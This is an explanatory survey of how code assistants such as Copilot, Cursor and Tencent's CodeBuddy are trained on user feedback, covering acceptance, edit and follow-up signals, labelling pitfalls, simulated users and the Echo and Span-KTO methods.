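# Training code models on feedback from their users: signals, poisoning, moderation and consent

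## How code assistants are trained, and where their users' feedback can enter

A code assistant, such as GitHub Copilot, Cursor or Claude Code, is software that writes or changes code, either while the programmer types or on request. Each is built on a code model, a large language model that has learned from a very large body of source code to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Programmers accept, delete, rewrite or complain about most of what these tools produce. Any such reaction that the provider records and could learn from counts as user feedback, and companies increasingly train the next version of the model on it.

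### Completion and agents

Completion is the older of the two main kinds of assistance. The editor shows a proposed continuation in grey at the cursor, and the programmer presses a key to accept it or keeps typing. The model receives the code before the cursor (the prefix) and after it (the suffix), and generates code to go between them. It has to be quick. JetBrains, a maker of programming editors, wanted its model to answer 90% of requests within half a second, so it kept its completion models to 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers (also called weights) that training sets (Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues, 2025, *Mellum*). Cursor's completion model, Tab, runs whenever the user types a character or moves the cursor, which amounts to over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain).

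An agent takes a task described in words and works directly on the project. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company's own agent model does this. Given a task x, the model picks an action a₁, which calls one or more tools to read or edit files, run shell commands, search the code or look something up on the web. The response y₁ is added to the model's input, the model picks a₂, and so on until it stops. The whole series is called a rollout, and it usually results in a changed set of files.

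A single request to a coding agent can set off many model and tool calls. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had opted into logging. The sessions contain 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls, or about nine calls per prompt. *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, a Microsoft analysis of Copilot traffic in June 2026, counts 761 million model calls in 13 million sessions, or nearly 60 per session. Users judge a code completion within seconds, but they often judge dozens of an agent's steps at once, so the training signal doesn't identify which step deserved the judgement. Users still gave feedback often in the *SWE-chat* sessions. They corrected, rejected or interrupted the agent, or reported a failure, in half of all turns. Only 59% of the code that agents wrote survived into commits, the saved changes that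 make up a project's history. These users are early adopters working in public, so the figures may not apply to everyone.

### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage, the model processes a huge corpus, and after each batch the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Formally, it lowers the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true next token. JetBrains pretrained Mellum on about 4 trillion tokens in two weeks, using 256 graphics processors. To prepare the model for code completion, the team cut half of the files at random into prefix, middle and suffix and put the pieces in the order suffix, prefix, middle, so that ordinary left-to-right prediction taught it to fill gaps. A company can skip the most expensive part by starting from someone else's model. Cursor built Composer 2 on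 Kimi K2.5, an openly available model with 1.04 trillion parameters, and continued its pretraining on a mix that was mostly code.

Supervised fine-tuning continues the same prediction training on a smaller set of examples that show the behaviour the developer wants. At this stage, JetBrains replaced the random cuts with gaps like those programmers leave, such as the body of a function or a loop, and added relevant code from elsewhere in the project. User feedback can enter here as a correction, which is the code a user leaves in place after changing or replacing the model's suggestion. The model is then trained to produce the corrected code.

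Reinforcement learning can train a model without a correct answer to copy. The model produces outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and the training program makes high-reward outputs more likely. For Composer 2, Cursor had the model attempt each task several times in a simulated coding session and compared the attempts with one another. The reward reflected whether the code was correct, concise and in line with good engineering practice, with smaller rewards and penalties for things like coding style and unfinished to-do lists. On CursorBench, a benchmark drawn from Cursor engineers' own sessions, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0, and Composer 2 scored 61.3 after all the further training. User feedback can enter reinforcement learning as the reward itself, with a positive number when the user accepts an output and a negative one when the user rejects it.

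Direct preference optimisation, a related method, trains a model on pairs of outputs, with one in each pair labelled as better. JetBrains used it as the last stage of training Mellum. On the company's benchmark, the model filled gaps with exactly the original programmer's code in 18% of cases after pretraining, 30% after fine-tuning and 43% after the preference stage. Another language model supplied the labels, and none came from users. A company can therefore run every stage of training without user feedback.

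### Once round the feedback loop

Suppose a programmer begins a function that reads a settings file, and the code assistant proposes six lines. The programmer accepts them, then corrects the file path in the second line. The editor logs the proposal and the acceptance, and may also log the correction.

Providers differ in how much they record. *All You Need Is Logs* (Bibaev, Golubev and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that JetBrains put into service at the end of 2020. The researchers collected only descriptive features, such as how many characters the user had already typed and whether the user had picked the same suggestion before, and the code never left the user's machine. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a completion system at Tencent, the Chinese technology company, that keeps the code and tracks what happens in the gap around the cursor until the programmer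 moves on.

The provider next filters the raw logs because, as Dong and colleagues point out, they are noisy and full of trial and error. Without a filter, the model would also be trained on abandoned attempts. One simple filter drops code with syntax errors. The provider uses what remains as training material. In the example, the six lines with the right path can serve as a correction and the keypress as a reward. The provider then updates the weights and saves the result as a checkpoint, a version of the model that it can test or put into service.

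An update can make the model worse in unforeseen ways, so companies test it. Cursor runs each new Composer checkpoint through its evaluation suites before release, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes three stages of testing for Copilot. First, automated tests check whether suggestions build and pass unit tests, and a second language model scores them. Developers inside the company then try the candidate in their own work. Finally, an A/B experiment serves the new model to some users and the old one to others and compares the results. When a checkpoint passes, the company releases it, users start reacting to its output, and the next round begins. A round takes about five hours for Composer.

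The data therefore depend on the model in service. Nobody can accept or reject a suggestion that the tool never showed.

Some feedback reaches the model more slowly, through the people who train it. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for a Copilot feature that predicts the programmer's next edit, and some of the changes address specific complaints from developers. Cognition, which makes the Windsurf editor, traces everything in its training runs back to the production environment or to feedback from users. Its engineers once noticed that the agent lacked efficient tools for looking up definitions and references, so they built the tools and trained the model again with them.

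### The parts around the model that can learn

Feedback can also change the components of a code assistant that come before and after the model. *FDI* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2024), a study of attacks through the feedback channel, lists seven parts, including the model, for which it found published examples of learning from users.

| Part | What it does | Feedback it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Turns away requests the tool should not answer | Prompts, and whether users accepted the result |
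| Example retriever | Finds earlier examples that resemble the request and adds them to the prompt | Prompts with the code users revised |
| Cache | Returns a stored answer when a request recurs | Prompts with the code users revised |
| Code model | Generates the code | Prompts with the code users revised |
| Output filter | Blocks insecure suggestions | Prompts, suggestions, and whether users accepted them |
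| Ranker | Puts several candidate suggestions in order | Suggestions, and whether users accepted them |
| Code fixer | Repairs errors in generated code | Suggestions paired with users' revised versions |

The example retriever and the cache can change without any training run. Once a user's revised code is in the store, the tool can use it for the next person with a similar request.

In the JetBrains system of 2020, conventional program analysis produces a list of valid candidates, and a model of less than 500 kilobytes ranks them. Bibaev and colleagues trained the model on 54,540 logged completion sessions from Python projects and tested it on 72,131 sessions from a different group of users. It ranked the right candidate first in 87% of cases, compared with 76% for the hand-written rules it replaced. In a live A/B test, the average number of typing actions per completion fell from 2.07 to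 1.83, a modest saving that users make many times a day.

A filter can also screen for usefulness. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain recount that in 2022 Parth Thakkar found such a filter in Copilot. It computed a score from 11 features, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing when the score fell below 15%. They guess that the score estimated the chance of acceptance, but it is unknown what GitHub trained the filter to predict.

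### From usage logs to retraining within hours

Like JetBrains, Facebook learned from logs. By 2021 it had recorded millions of autocompletion choices by its own programmers in the language Hack, and *Improving Code Autocompletion with Transfer Learning* (2021) fine-tuned models on real choices of this kind. JetBrains repeated its cycle of collecting, training and testing with new preview releases of its editors. Cursor's cycle was much shorter. In September 2025 it needed 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a checkpoint of Tab and collect the data for the next training step, while most providers released a new model every few months. By March 2026 Cursor had extended the approach from completion to its agent, Composer.

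### Why simulated users are a poor substitute

Usage records are attractive partly because of their cost. Expert annotation is expensive and good human-written text is in limited supply, while a deployed tool produces records of use as a by-product. In an early log study, Bibaev and colleagues gave another reason for preferring logs. Earlier research had found that artificial completion examples, which researchers cut out of finished code, differ significantly from the completions programmers ask for.

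For agents, the same argument now concerns the user rather than the examples. Reinforcement learning works best when the training environment matches the one the model will meet in use. Cursor can copy the computer side closely. Each training task runs in its own virtual machine with a full development environment, and the tools rely on a duplicate of the company's production backend. But Jackson and colleagues write that "it's much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it." Developers usually simulate the person with a language model instructed to play the user, and several teams have measured how far such simulators fall short.

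Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the language model that normally plays the customer in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, with 451 people. They compared the people with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks. The simulators tended to give all their information at the start, and when the agent made a mistake they adjusted without complaint, whereas people objected. The simulators also rated the agent more generously than people did. The best simulator scored 76.0 on an index from 0 to 100 that combines behaviour, task outcomes and ratings, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

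In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran one fixed agent on τ-bench with different users. It succeeded in 63.6% of interactions with real people and in 82.4–84.4% when leading commercial models played the user. An agent trained with such simulated users therefore practises on easier interactions than it will have with real people.

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compares real and simulated users who ask a chatbot for code. The researchers gave 24 simulators the goals from 5,000 real conversations, sorted the users' behaviour into 500 clusters, and compared how often each cluster occurred among real and simulated users. Their main measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical. It was 0.028 between two sets of real users and 0.246 between real users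 and the best simulator. The gap is therefore not limited to customer service, but the study covered only chat conversations, so it does not settle how well simulators imitate someone supervising an agent.

A provider may not be able to pick out good user simulators with existing tests. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately spoiled simulated users in ten ways and tried four existing evaluation methods on them. No method caught more than six of the ten flaws. Some combined scores even favoured simulated users instructed to accept broken work, a particularly harmful trait for a simulated programmer to pass on to a code model.

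The case against simulators is weaker for purpose-built ones. In the comparison by Phan and colleagues, every simulator with special training came within 10.3 percentage points of the success rate with real people. Agents trained with the team's own simulator, Mimesis, also outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 in the user's role when tested with each of nine other simulators, although these tests did not involve real users. But Mimesis was itself trained on records of human conversations. Better simulators reduce the need for live feedback in each training run, but developers still need data from real users.

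Simulation also lets a training program set the same task many times and compare the attempts, whereas a working programmer usually sees one attempt and reacts to it once, perhaps wrongly. Jackson and colleagues themselves say that simulated environments have worked very well and remain the main way of training models like Composer. A test in a virtual machine can easily check whether code runs. Live feedback is more useful for questions that no test suite covers, such as what the programmer meant by a vague request, or whether a working solution was the one they wanted.

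## What counts as feedback from a programmer

To learn from a programmer's reaction, a provider has to decide whether it was a judgement and, if so, of what. When a programmer accepts six suggested lines, the editor logs the same event whether they read the lines closely or just wanted them on the screen while thinking.

### Explicit feedback, implicit feedback and corrections

Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs up, a rating, a bug report or a message that tells the agent to undo its work. Implicit feedback is a judgement the provider infers from behaviour, for example when a user accepts a suggestion, deletes it later or asks for the same thing again. Explicit judgements can be mistaken, but with implicit feedback the provider can also be wrong about whether the user made a judgement at all.

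A correction is the code the user ends up with, so a user who deletes a suggestion and writes nothing in its place has given implicit feedback but no correction. A message such as "sort it the other way round" isn't a correction in this sense either, although Baumann and colleagues call such messages corrections.

Providers can record at least seven signals:

| Signal | How the provider records it | When it arrives | How common it is | What it leaves out |
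|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | A button or form beside the output | Whenever the user chooses | Rare | Often the reason, and the views of everyone who did not rate |
| Acceptance | A keypress or click | Within seconds | Roughly 10–30% of completions shown | Whether the code works |
| Dismissal | The Escape key, or further typing | Within seconds | The other 70–90% | Whether the code, the timing or the wait was at fault |
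| Edit | Repeated snapshots of the file | Mostly within 15 minutes | Frequent | Why the user made it |
| Survival | A comparison of the model's code with a later file or commit | Minutes to weeks | Available for any code the tool can still trace | How carefully anyone read the code |
| Follow-up message | The conversation log | Often within minutes of a response | Frequent, but most contain no judgement | Users who leave without writing |
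| Merged change | The project's record of reviewed changes | After review, which can take days | At most once per proposed change | Which lines the reviewers liked, and often why they refused |

### Acceptance and dismissal

Acceptance means the user took the code, and correctness means the code does what it should. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a report from Alibaba on training signals, illustrates the difference with an assistant that writes a function that calls itself endlessly. The user reads only the function's first line, replies that it looks fine and moves on.

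Acceptance also depends heavily on the developer. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the developer's decision before the suggestion appeared. They had six months of logs from a large technology company, covering about 66,000 suggestions to 113 developers on 12 projects. Each entry recorded the code before the cursor, the suggestion, the time it took to generate, the editor version, the developer's decision and any changes to accepted code before the next suggestion.

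Developers were more likely to accept a suggestion when they had accepted many others in the previous seven days, when many had been accepted in the same project over that period, or when they had longer gaps between suggestions. The suggestion's length, its similarity to the preceding code and the time it took to generate did not usefully distinguish accepted suggestions from rejected ones.

The researchers then trained a small neural network on 12 features, using the earliest 80% of the logs, and tested it on the rest. It predicted 97.3% of decisions correctly, but the published figures imply that developers accepted only about 10% of the test suggestions, so always predicting rejection would have been right about 90% of the time. In an earlier study of Copilot, which Jiang and colleagues cite, developers rejected about 70% of suggestions. On a test set with equal numbers of acceptances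 and rejections, the network's accuracy was 92.2%. Removing the developer's past acceptance rate lowered accuracy on the full test set by 6.5 percentage points. Removing the editor version instead lowered it by 7.4 points, perhaps because newer editor versions tended to come with newer models.

A provider that compares two models by acceptance rate may therefore be measuring a difference between the models' users. The study does not show that developers ignore quality, because none of its features measured whether the code was right or matched what the developer wanted. Jiang and colleagues call this the most critical factor.

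Dismissals are harder to interpret. A programmer who is still choosing a variable name might type over a correct loop that the tool suggests. Developers at the company complained about slow suggestions and about frequent ones that broke their concentration, so a dismissal can be a reasonable response to the interruption rather than to the code. A provider can sometimes tell the two apart by checking what the programmer writes next. If the same loop appears a minute later, the suggestion was good but came too early.

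No response is an even weaker signal. The user may not have seen a suggestion that disappeared at the next keystroke, and a user who closes the editor has not rejected the suggestion.

### Edits and survival

*How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) examines how programmers edited completions after accepting them. An extension to the VS Code editor saved the programmer's file after every one-second pause. The researchers dropped snapshots less than ten seconds apart and compared the rest to find changes to the model's lines. They checked 125 before-and-after pairs by hand and found that their program had detected 94.7% of the edits. The dataset contains 53,614 pairs from 1,141 developers, who had all agreed to share their code. The completions came from models of 2024 and early 2025, so newer models may perform better.

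Developers abandoned 31% of the accepted completions within 15 minutes, and 21% of first edits removed the code. Most completions either stayed nearly whole or disappeared. The number of edits dropped steeply after the first 15 minutes.

Programmers may edit a model's code without finding fault with it. A language model sorted the snapshots by purpose and classed 56% as changes to what the code did, 14% as improvements in quality and 9% as removals. Another 10% customised the code, for instance by renaming a variable or changing the text of a message. Such an edit may add a fact the code model could not have known. A provider that takes training examples from the final code collects these local details along with the repairs.

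Suppose a programmer accepts a function and deletes it an hour later. The function gets a positive label if the label is based on acceptance or on whether the code is still there after 15 minutes, but a negative one if the check happens at the end of the day. The negative label is right if the programmer found a bug, but neither label reflects the code's quality if the team dropped the feature. More of the project changes as time passes, so a late deletion should get less weight than an immediate one unless something like a failed test explains it.

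Bad code can also survive because nobody looked at it. In Baumann and colleagues' data, 55.9% of agent-written code survived into commits when the user and the agent both wrote part of the committed code, and 65.0% when the agent wrote more than 99% of it. They caution that the higher figure may reflect better code or less scrutiny. Commits written almost entirely by agents also introduced about three times as many security flaws per line, so less scrutiny is the more likely explanation.

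### Labelling the next message

With agents, the richest signal is often the user's next message, but a request for more work is easily mistaken for a complaint about the work so far. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 11,579 sessions in Cursor and GitHub Copilot, in which developers rarely specified the whole task at the start and refined their requests as they went. A rule that treated every follow-up as dissatisfaction would count these ordinary refinements as failures.

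*The Verification Horizon* sets out a much finer rule. The Qwen team took conversations between senior engineers at the company and a coding assistant, and had a language model label each user message as positive, neutral or negative towards the assistant's previous response. The labelling model had to quote the user's words as evidence and lean towards neutral when in doubt. Messages containing both praise and criticism counted as negative, and the opening message, which only describes the task, always counted as neutral.

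The judge separately recorded whether the user's verdict was fair. It marked a user's rejection of correct work as negative but unreasonable, and the team advises giving such messages less weight or discarding them. The approval of the endless function is positive but unreasonable, and the team warns against using such cases as good examples.

The team's own examples show how much the label depends on context:

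| The user's message | Situation | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "Okay, next let's test Scenario B" | The assistant has just tested Scenario A | Neutral |
| "Based on this data structure, add a created_at field" | The assistant designed the structure | Positive |
| "Use session-based authentication instead" | The user had not specified a method | Neutral |
| "Did you forget to add the index?" | The assistant left the index out | Negative |
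| A pasted error | The user ran the assistant's code | Negative |
| A pasted error | The assistant had asked for it | Neutral |
| A complaint that the assistant can't even read a file | Another program had locked the file | Negative, unreasonable |

"Okay, next" is neutral here because "okay" only leads into a new task. It would be positive if it clearly referred to the previous result. Under the instructions, "help me change..." counts as an implicit rejection. But in one of their examples, a user asks for a "remember me" option, receives it and then wants automatic login instead, and the label is neutral because the assistant had done what the user asked.

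The team labelled 535,737 rounds (a user message with the assistant's response) in 125,528 conversations. Excluding opening messages, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. The judge's confidence was high for 81.8% of its negative labels but only 18.7% of its neutral ones. Of the complaints, 56.6% were about faulty execution and 21.1% were about misunderstood requests.

The share of negative messages was 60.8% in conversations the judge classed as failures and 7.6% in those it classed as successes. The team counts this as cross-validation, but the same model assigned both labels in one pass, so a misreading could affect both. The judge rated about 0.8% of the complaints unfair, but this figure may be unreliable because the judge saw only summaries of the tool calls and couldn't always determine who had caused an error.

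Baumann and colleagues, who also used language models as judges, found pushback more than twice as often as the Qwen team found negative messages. Even without counting interruptions, pushback followed about 46% of prompts. The gap may come from differences in users and agents, or from the Qwen team's preference for neutral labels.

### Training on the labels

The Qwen team trained models on the labelled conversations in three ways. The baseline was ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which ignored the labels and trained the model to imitate every assistant response. A reweighted version multiplied the training loss by 1.2 for responses with positive labels, 1.0 for neutral ones and 0.8 for negative ones, so the model still learned to imitate responses that users had disliked, but less strongly.

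The remaining method, Span-KTO, pushes the model away from those responses. For each response S, which covers everything the agent did for one user request, the training program computes

r(S) = Σₜ [log π(yₜ) − log π₀(yₜ)].

Here π(yₜ) is the probability that the model in training gives to token yₜ after the preceding text, and π₀(yₜ) is the probability from a frozen copy saved before training. If r is above zero, the model has become more likely to write that response. The program subtracts a running average z of recent values to get a = r − z. It then minimises −σ(βa) for a positive label or −σ(−βa) for a negative one. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how sharply the loss changes with a. Minimising the loss raises a for responses users approved of and lowers it for those they objected to. The program uses ordinary fine-tuning for neutral responses.

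On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs for agents to fix, the baseline solved 54.2% of tasks, the reweighted version 55.2% and Span-KTO 59.8%. On an internal company benchmark, Span-KTO raised the score from 14.8% to 28.1%. On OctoBench, which tests how well agents follow instructions, Span-KTO (67.4%) barely beat the reweighted version (67.0%), and the baseline scored 62.3%.

Discarding the disliked responses, by giving them a weight of zero, lowered the model's average score on three versions of SWE-bench from a baseline of 41.8% to 37.2%. The score was 35.1% at a weight of 0.5 and 44.4% at 0.8. The team thinks the disliked responses still contain useful material, which is plausible, since an engineer may object to one line in an hour of sound work.

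These results are good evidence that labels from ordinary conversation can improve a coding agent. But the comparison uses each method's best checkpoint, which may inflate the scores, and most of the benchmarks measure whether the agent completes a set task rather than whether users are happier with it. A run with shuffled labels would show how much of the gain comes from users' judgements rather than the training method.

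### Replies to reviews and merged changes

Programmers usually submit finished work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that others review before merging them into the project. CodeRabbit is an AI agent that comments on pull requests and can use developers' explicit feedback in later reviews. For *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 31,073 of its comments and the developers' replies. The comments came from 10,191 pull requests in 239 open-source repositories, between September 2023 and September 2025. The researchers sorted 297 cases by hand and had GPT-5.1 label the rest. The model's agreement with the researchers' own labels was 0.74 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

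Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%. The share accepted rose by about half a percentage point a month. A comment counted as accepted only if the developer showed agreement or an intention to act, as discussed only if the developer tagged another person, and otherwise as rejected. A noncommittal reply would count as a rejection here but as neutral under the Qwen team's rules, so the two rejection rates are not comparable.

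The reasons for rejection matter more for training. In 42.0% of rejections, the advice was technically valid but did not suit the developer. One developer, for example, declined extra error handling because the function was only a prototype. If a model learned to avoid every comment of this kind, it would stop raising real problems in code where they matter. In another 43.3%, the developer considered the comment a false alarm. GPT-5.1 assigned the reasons using only the comment and the reply, so it could not check whether the developer was right.

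Lin and colleagues also trained models to predict rejection from the comment and the code change. The best reached an F1 score of 76%, a measure that combines the share of predicted rejections that were real with the share of real rejections the model caught. But if the 297 test cases had the same share of rejections as the full dataset, a program that predicted rejection every time would score 72%. The replies seem to contain a learnable pattern, but the gain over that simple program is small.

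Whether reviewers merge the pull request is a later and coarser signal. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) examines 654 rejected pull requests by five coding agents and by people. In 67.9% of them, the reviewers left no clear explanation. Some reviewers distrusted code because AI wrote it, and the agent Devin automatically withdrew inactive requests, so an unmerged request does not necessarily contain bad code. A merge covers everything in the request, including anything people wrote themselves.

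### One session, several labels

In this invented session, a programmer asks an agent at 10:00 for a function that totals sales by customer, and says the relevant column in the data file is named "customer", when it is actually named "client". The agent writes the function as described, and the programmer accepts it. At 10:03 the programmer types "okay, next write the help text for the export page", and the agent does so. At 10:20 the programmer runs the function, gets an error and pastes it into the chat with the words "your function is broken". Two minutes later the programmer notices the wrong name and changes it in the code. At 11:15 the programmer learns that the accounting system already produces these totals, and deletes the function. The next day, reviewers merge the pull request, which now contains only the help text.

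| Signal | Label for the function |
|---|---|
| Rating | None, because the user gave none |
| Acceptance at 10:00 | Positive |
| "Okay, next" at 10:03 | Neutral |
| Survival after 15 minutes | Positive, with every line intact |
| Complaint at 10:20 | Negative, but unreasonable |
| Edit at 10:22 | A correction, with "client" in place of "customer" |
| Survival after two hours | Negative |
| Merged change | Positive for the pull request, which no longer contains the function |

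The agent did nothing wrong. The complaint is unfair because the programmer supplied the wrong name, but a judge model could detect that only if the conversation or the file showed it. The complaint may also count against the wrong piece of work, because the Qwen team's rules apply a label to the previous response, which at 10:20 was the help text. The correction is right for this data file, but a model trained on the correction without the file would learn to replace the name the user had given.

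### Who gives feedback

Selection bias arises when the people or events in a dataset differ systematically from those left out. Suppose that 80% of a tool's users are satisfied, and that 2% of the satisfied users and 10% of the dissatisfied ones leave a rating. Out of 1,000 users, 16 satisfied and 20 dissatisfied ones leave ratings, so only 44% of the ratings are positive. In general, if a share q of users is satisfied, and satisfied and dissatisfied users leave ratings at rates s and d, the positive share of the ratings is qs / (qs + (1 − q)d). Collecting more ratings in the same way doesn't remove the bias, because this share doesn't depend on the number of users.

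The Qwen data show a similar imbalance. About 85% of the messages that contained a judgement were negative, yet the judge model classed 90% of the conversations as full or partial successes. *The Verification Horizon* attributes this to users moving on to their next request when the work is good. The last response in each conversation gets no reply. These responses make up nearly a quarter of the total (125,528 conversations and 535,737 rounds), and they include both work that satisfied users and work that made them give up.

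Replies to CodeRabbit are even more selective. Developers answered only 31,073 of the 332,693 comments that Lin and colleagues found, or about 9%. The rest may include good advice that developers followed without replying, and comments they ignored. The researchers also kept only projects with more than 20 pull requests that mentioned the tool, which removed most teams that had tried it briefly and stopped.

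Feedback also depends on which users give it. The Qwen team's feedback came from senior engineers at one company, and a model that adapts to their preference for short answers may explain too little for a beginner. A provider can give more weight to groups that rarely respond, but this does not correct for differences within a group, such as between beginners who complain and those who leave without complaining. The provider would do better to ask a random sample of users for their verdict and record who declines.

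Missing sessions can change the results a good deal. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rate the success of each recorded session from 0 to 100, and the average was 73.2. They calculated that if users had abandoned 10% of all sessions without leaving a record, and each scored zero, the true average would be 65.9. With 30% missing, it would be 51.2.

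## Learning from the code that users end up with

A rating or a keypress shows at most whether the user liked a suggestion. A correction also contains an alternative, which the model can learn to write through ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Echo, the Tencent system that Dong and colleagues described in May 2026, collects such corrections from the company's coding assistant, CodeBuddy, without asking users for ratings.

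### From a gap in the file to a training example

For every completion request, Echo keeps the code before and after the cursor as fixed anchors and tracks what appears between them. In this invented example, a programmer is writing a function that averages train delays:

```python
def average_delay(trips):
    delays = [t.delay for t in trips]
    ▌
def print_report(trips):
```

The model proposes `return sum(delays) / len(delays)`, and the programmer accepts it. On a day without trips, the function divides by zero and crashes, so the programmer adds a check. The programmer then writes a second function underneath and starts working on another file.

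Echo treats the gap as in progress while both anchors are still in the file and the cursor is between them. It stops when the user edits a different file, or changes or deletes an anchor. It then extracts everything in the gap:

```python
    if not delays:
        return 0
    return sum(delays) / len(delays)

def worst_delay(trips):
    return max(t.delay for t in trips)
```

This extract is too much for one suggestion, so a second language model, the teacher, trims it to the single logical unit that the user needed at the moment of the request, short enough to check in seconds. Here it would keep the first three lines. The teacher may cut and tidy the code but is not supposed to change its logic.

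A language model then filters the examples, checking that the syntax is valid and the variable names are consistent, and screening out passwords and malicious patterns. Next, Echo keeps fewer very short examples, such as closing brackets, which the model already handles well, and more blocks of medium length. It also keeps fewer examples that the model finds extremely improbable, because many of these are large pasted blocks.

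Finally, Echo trains the model to produce the trimmed code. If P is the code before the cursor, S the code after it and c₁, …, c_T the tokens of the trimmed code, the training program minimises

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(cₜ | P, S, c₁, …, cₜ₋₁).

This is the pretraining loss summed over the tokens of the user's code, where θ is the model's weights. Suppose that in the example the model gave the highest probability to `return` and only 5% to `if`. The `if` token then adds about 3.0 to the loss. If training raises its probability to 40%, it adds only 0.9. The model would have written the last line anyway, so the tokens in that line add almost nothing to the loss and barely change the weights.

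The model learns what to write in place of the original suggestion, but the formula does not include the suggestion itself, so nothing marks it as bad. Besides corrections to accepted code, Echo also makes examples from gaps where the user accepted a suggestion unchanged or ignored it and typed something else.

### Learning to suggest nothing

Completion requests go out continuously, even while the user is deleting code or moving through the file. A model trained only on gaps that users filled would learn to propose something every time. Echo therefore includes examples whose correct output is empty. The language model that checks the data also judges from the context whether any code is needed, and Echo discards examples where this judgement conflicts with what the user left in the gap.

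With 50,000 examples, the best ratio of empty to non-empty ones was 1:10, or about 4,500 empty examples. When the share was larger, the model made too few suggestions. Dong and colleagues also found that the share of empty examples should shrink as the dataset grows, because the model easily learns to suggest nothing and can do so too often.

GitHub had similar trouble with the Copilot feature that predicts a programmer's next edit. Its first training set came from pull requests, which show only finished code and contain almost no cases where the right action is to leave the code alone. The model tended not to edit unfinished lines and performed worse than an ordinary language model, so GitHub recorded editing sessions from volunteers inside the company instead. Echo's anchors avoid the problem of showing only finished code because they pair the final code with the unfinished file that the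 model received.

Later, developers complained that the feature interrupted them too often, and GitHub added more examples without an edit. In an A/B test of the May 2025 release, the tool showed 18.8% fewer suggestions and the acceptance rate rose by 23.2%. If both figures are relative changes and the acceptance rate is a share of suggestions shown, developers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.812 × 1.232 ≈ 1.00). By the same calculation, they accepted about 4% fewer after the November release, although the acceptance rate rose by 26.5%. Fewer interruptions are a benefit, but a higher acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean that the tool contributes more code.

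A provider can also put a filter in front of the model without changing the model itself, as Jiang and colleagues proposed doing with their predictor of acceptance. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) describes a filter that uses only the developer's behaviour, not the prompt or the model's confidence.

### Results at Tencent

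Dong and colleagues started from DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, an openly available model, and continued its pretraining on 500 billion tokens of code. They then fine-tuned it on 50,000 Echo examples and compared the result with a model fine-tuned on conventional human-written data. CodeBuddy had over 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud, who each made an average of 273 completion requests a day, so 50,000 examples is less than 2% of the number of requests made in one day.

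| Users | Measure | Baseline | With Echo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent Cloud | Acceptance rate | 25.7% | 35.7% |
| Tencent Cloud | Share of code written by the AI | 35.2% | 38.3% |
| External | Acceptance rate | 25.01% | 37.55% |
| External | Share of code written by the AI | 36.05% | 40.58% |

The Tencent Cloud figures come from the start and end of a five-month period. Dong and colleagues do not report how often the tool showed a suggestion in that time. If the tool had stopped showing 28 of every 100 suggestions, all of them ones that users would have rejected, acceptance would have risen from 25.7% to 35.7% even if its code had not improved. But the AI's share of the code would then have stayed the same, and it rose by 3.1 points, so showing fewer suggestions is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

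Showing fewer suggestions may still explain much of the rise in acceptance rate. In relative terms, the acceptance rate inside Tencent Cloud rose by 39%, but the AI's share of the code rose by only 9%. If both measures cover the same suggestions, users either saw fewer suggestions per line of finished code or accepted shorter ones.

The external results help check whether the model had merely learned the habits of one company's programmers. Acceptance rose in every language group, from 24.8% to 41.8% in Python and from 28.6% to 38.3% in Java, which had the smallest gain. A shift towards languages where completion works better therefore can't explain the result.

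The team also trained models on between 30,000 and 200,000 Python examples. BLEU scores generally rose with the amount of data, apart from some outliers that the team blamed on unstable training. BLEU counts the short sequences of words or symbols that an output shares with a reference text, but does not test whether the code works.

### What five months of rising acceptance can show

During the five months, the team kept changing how it extracted, trimmed, filtered and mixed examples. The monthly figures show that users accepted more from the system as a whole, but not how much of the increase came from training on users' code.

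Acceptance can also rise because users change. In *Sea Change in Software Development*, Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards (2023) found that acceptance among 934,533 Copilot users increased with time since adoption and was still increasing after six months. They attributed this to users getting used to the tool, but it may also have happened because people who disliked the tool stopped using it. Acceptance was 31.9% among the fifth of developers with the least previous activity on GitHub and 26.2% among the most active fifth. This difference is smaller than Echo's ten-point gain, so a change in the mix of users probably explains only part of that gain.

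The external comparison is stronger because it covers two named models within one product. But Dong and colleagues do not say whether they assigned users to the models at random, or whether both models ran in the same weeks. In a randomised comparison, practice, deadlines and editor updates affect both groups about equally, so a difference in results can be attributed to the model. They mention using online A/B tests to choose the mix of examples, but give no results from them.

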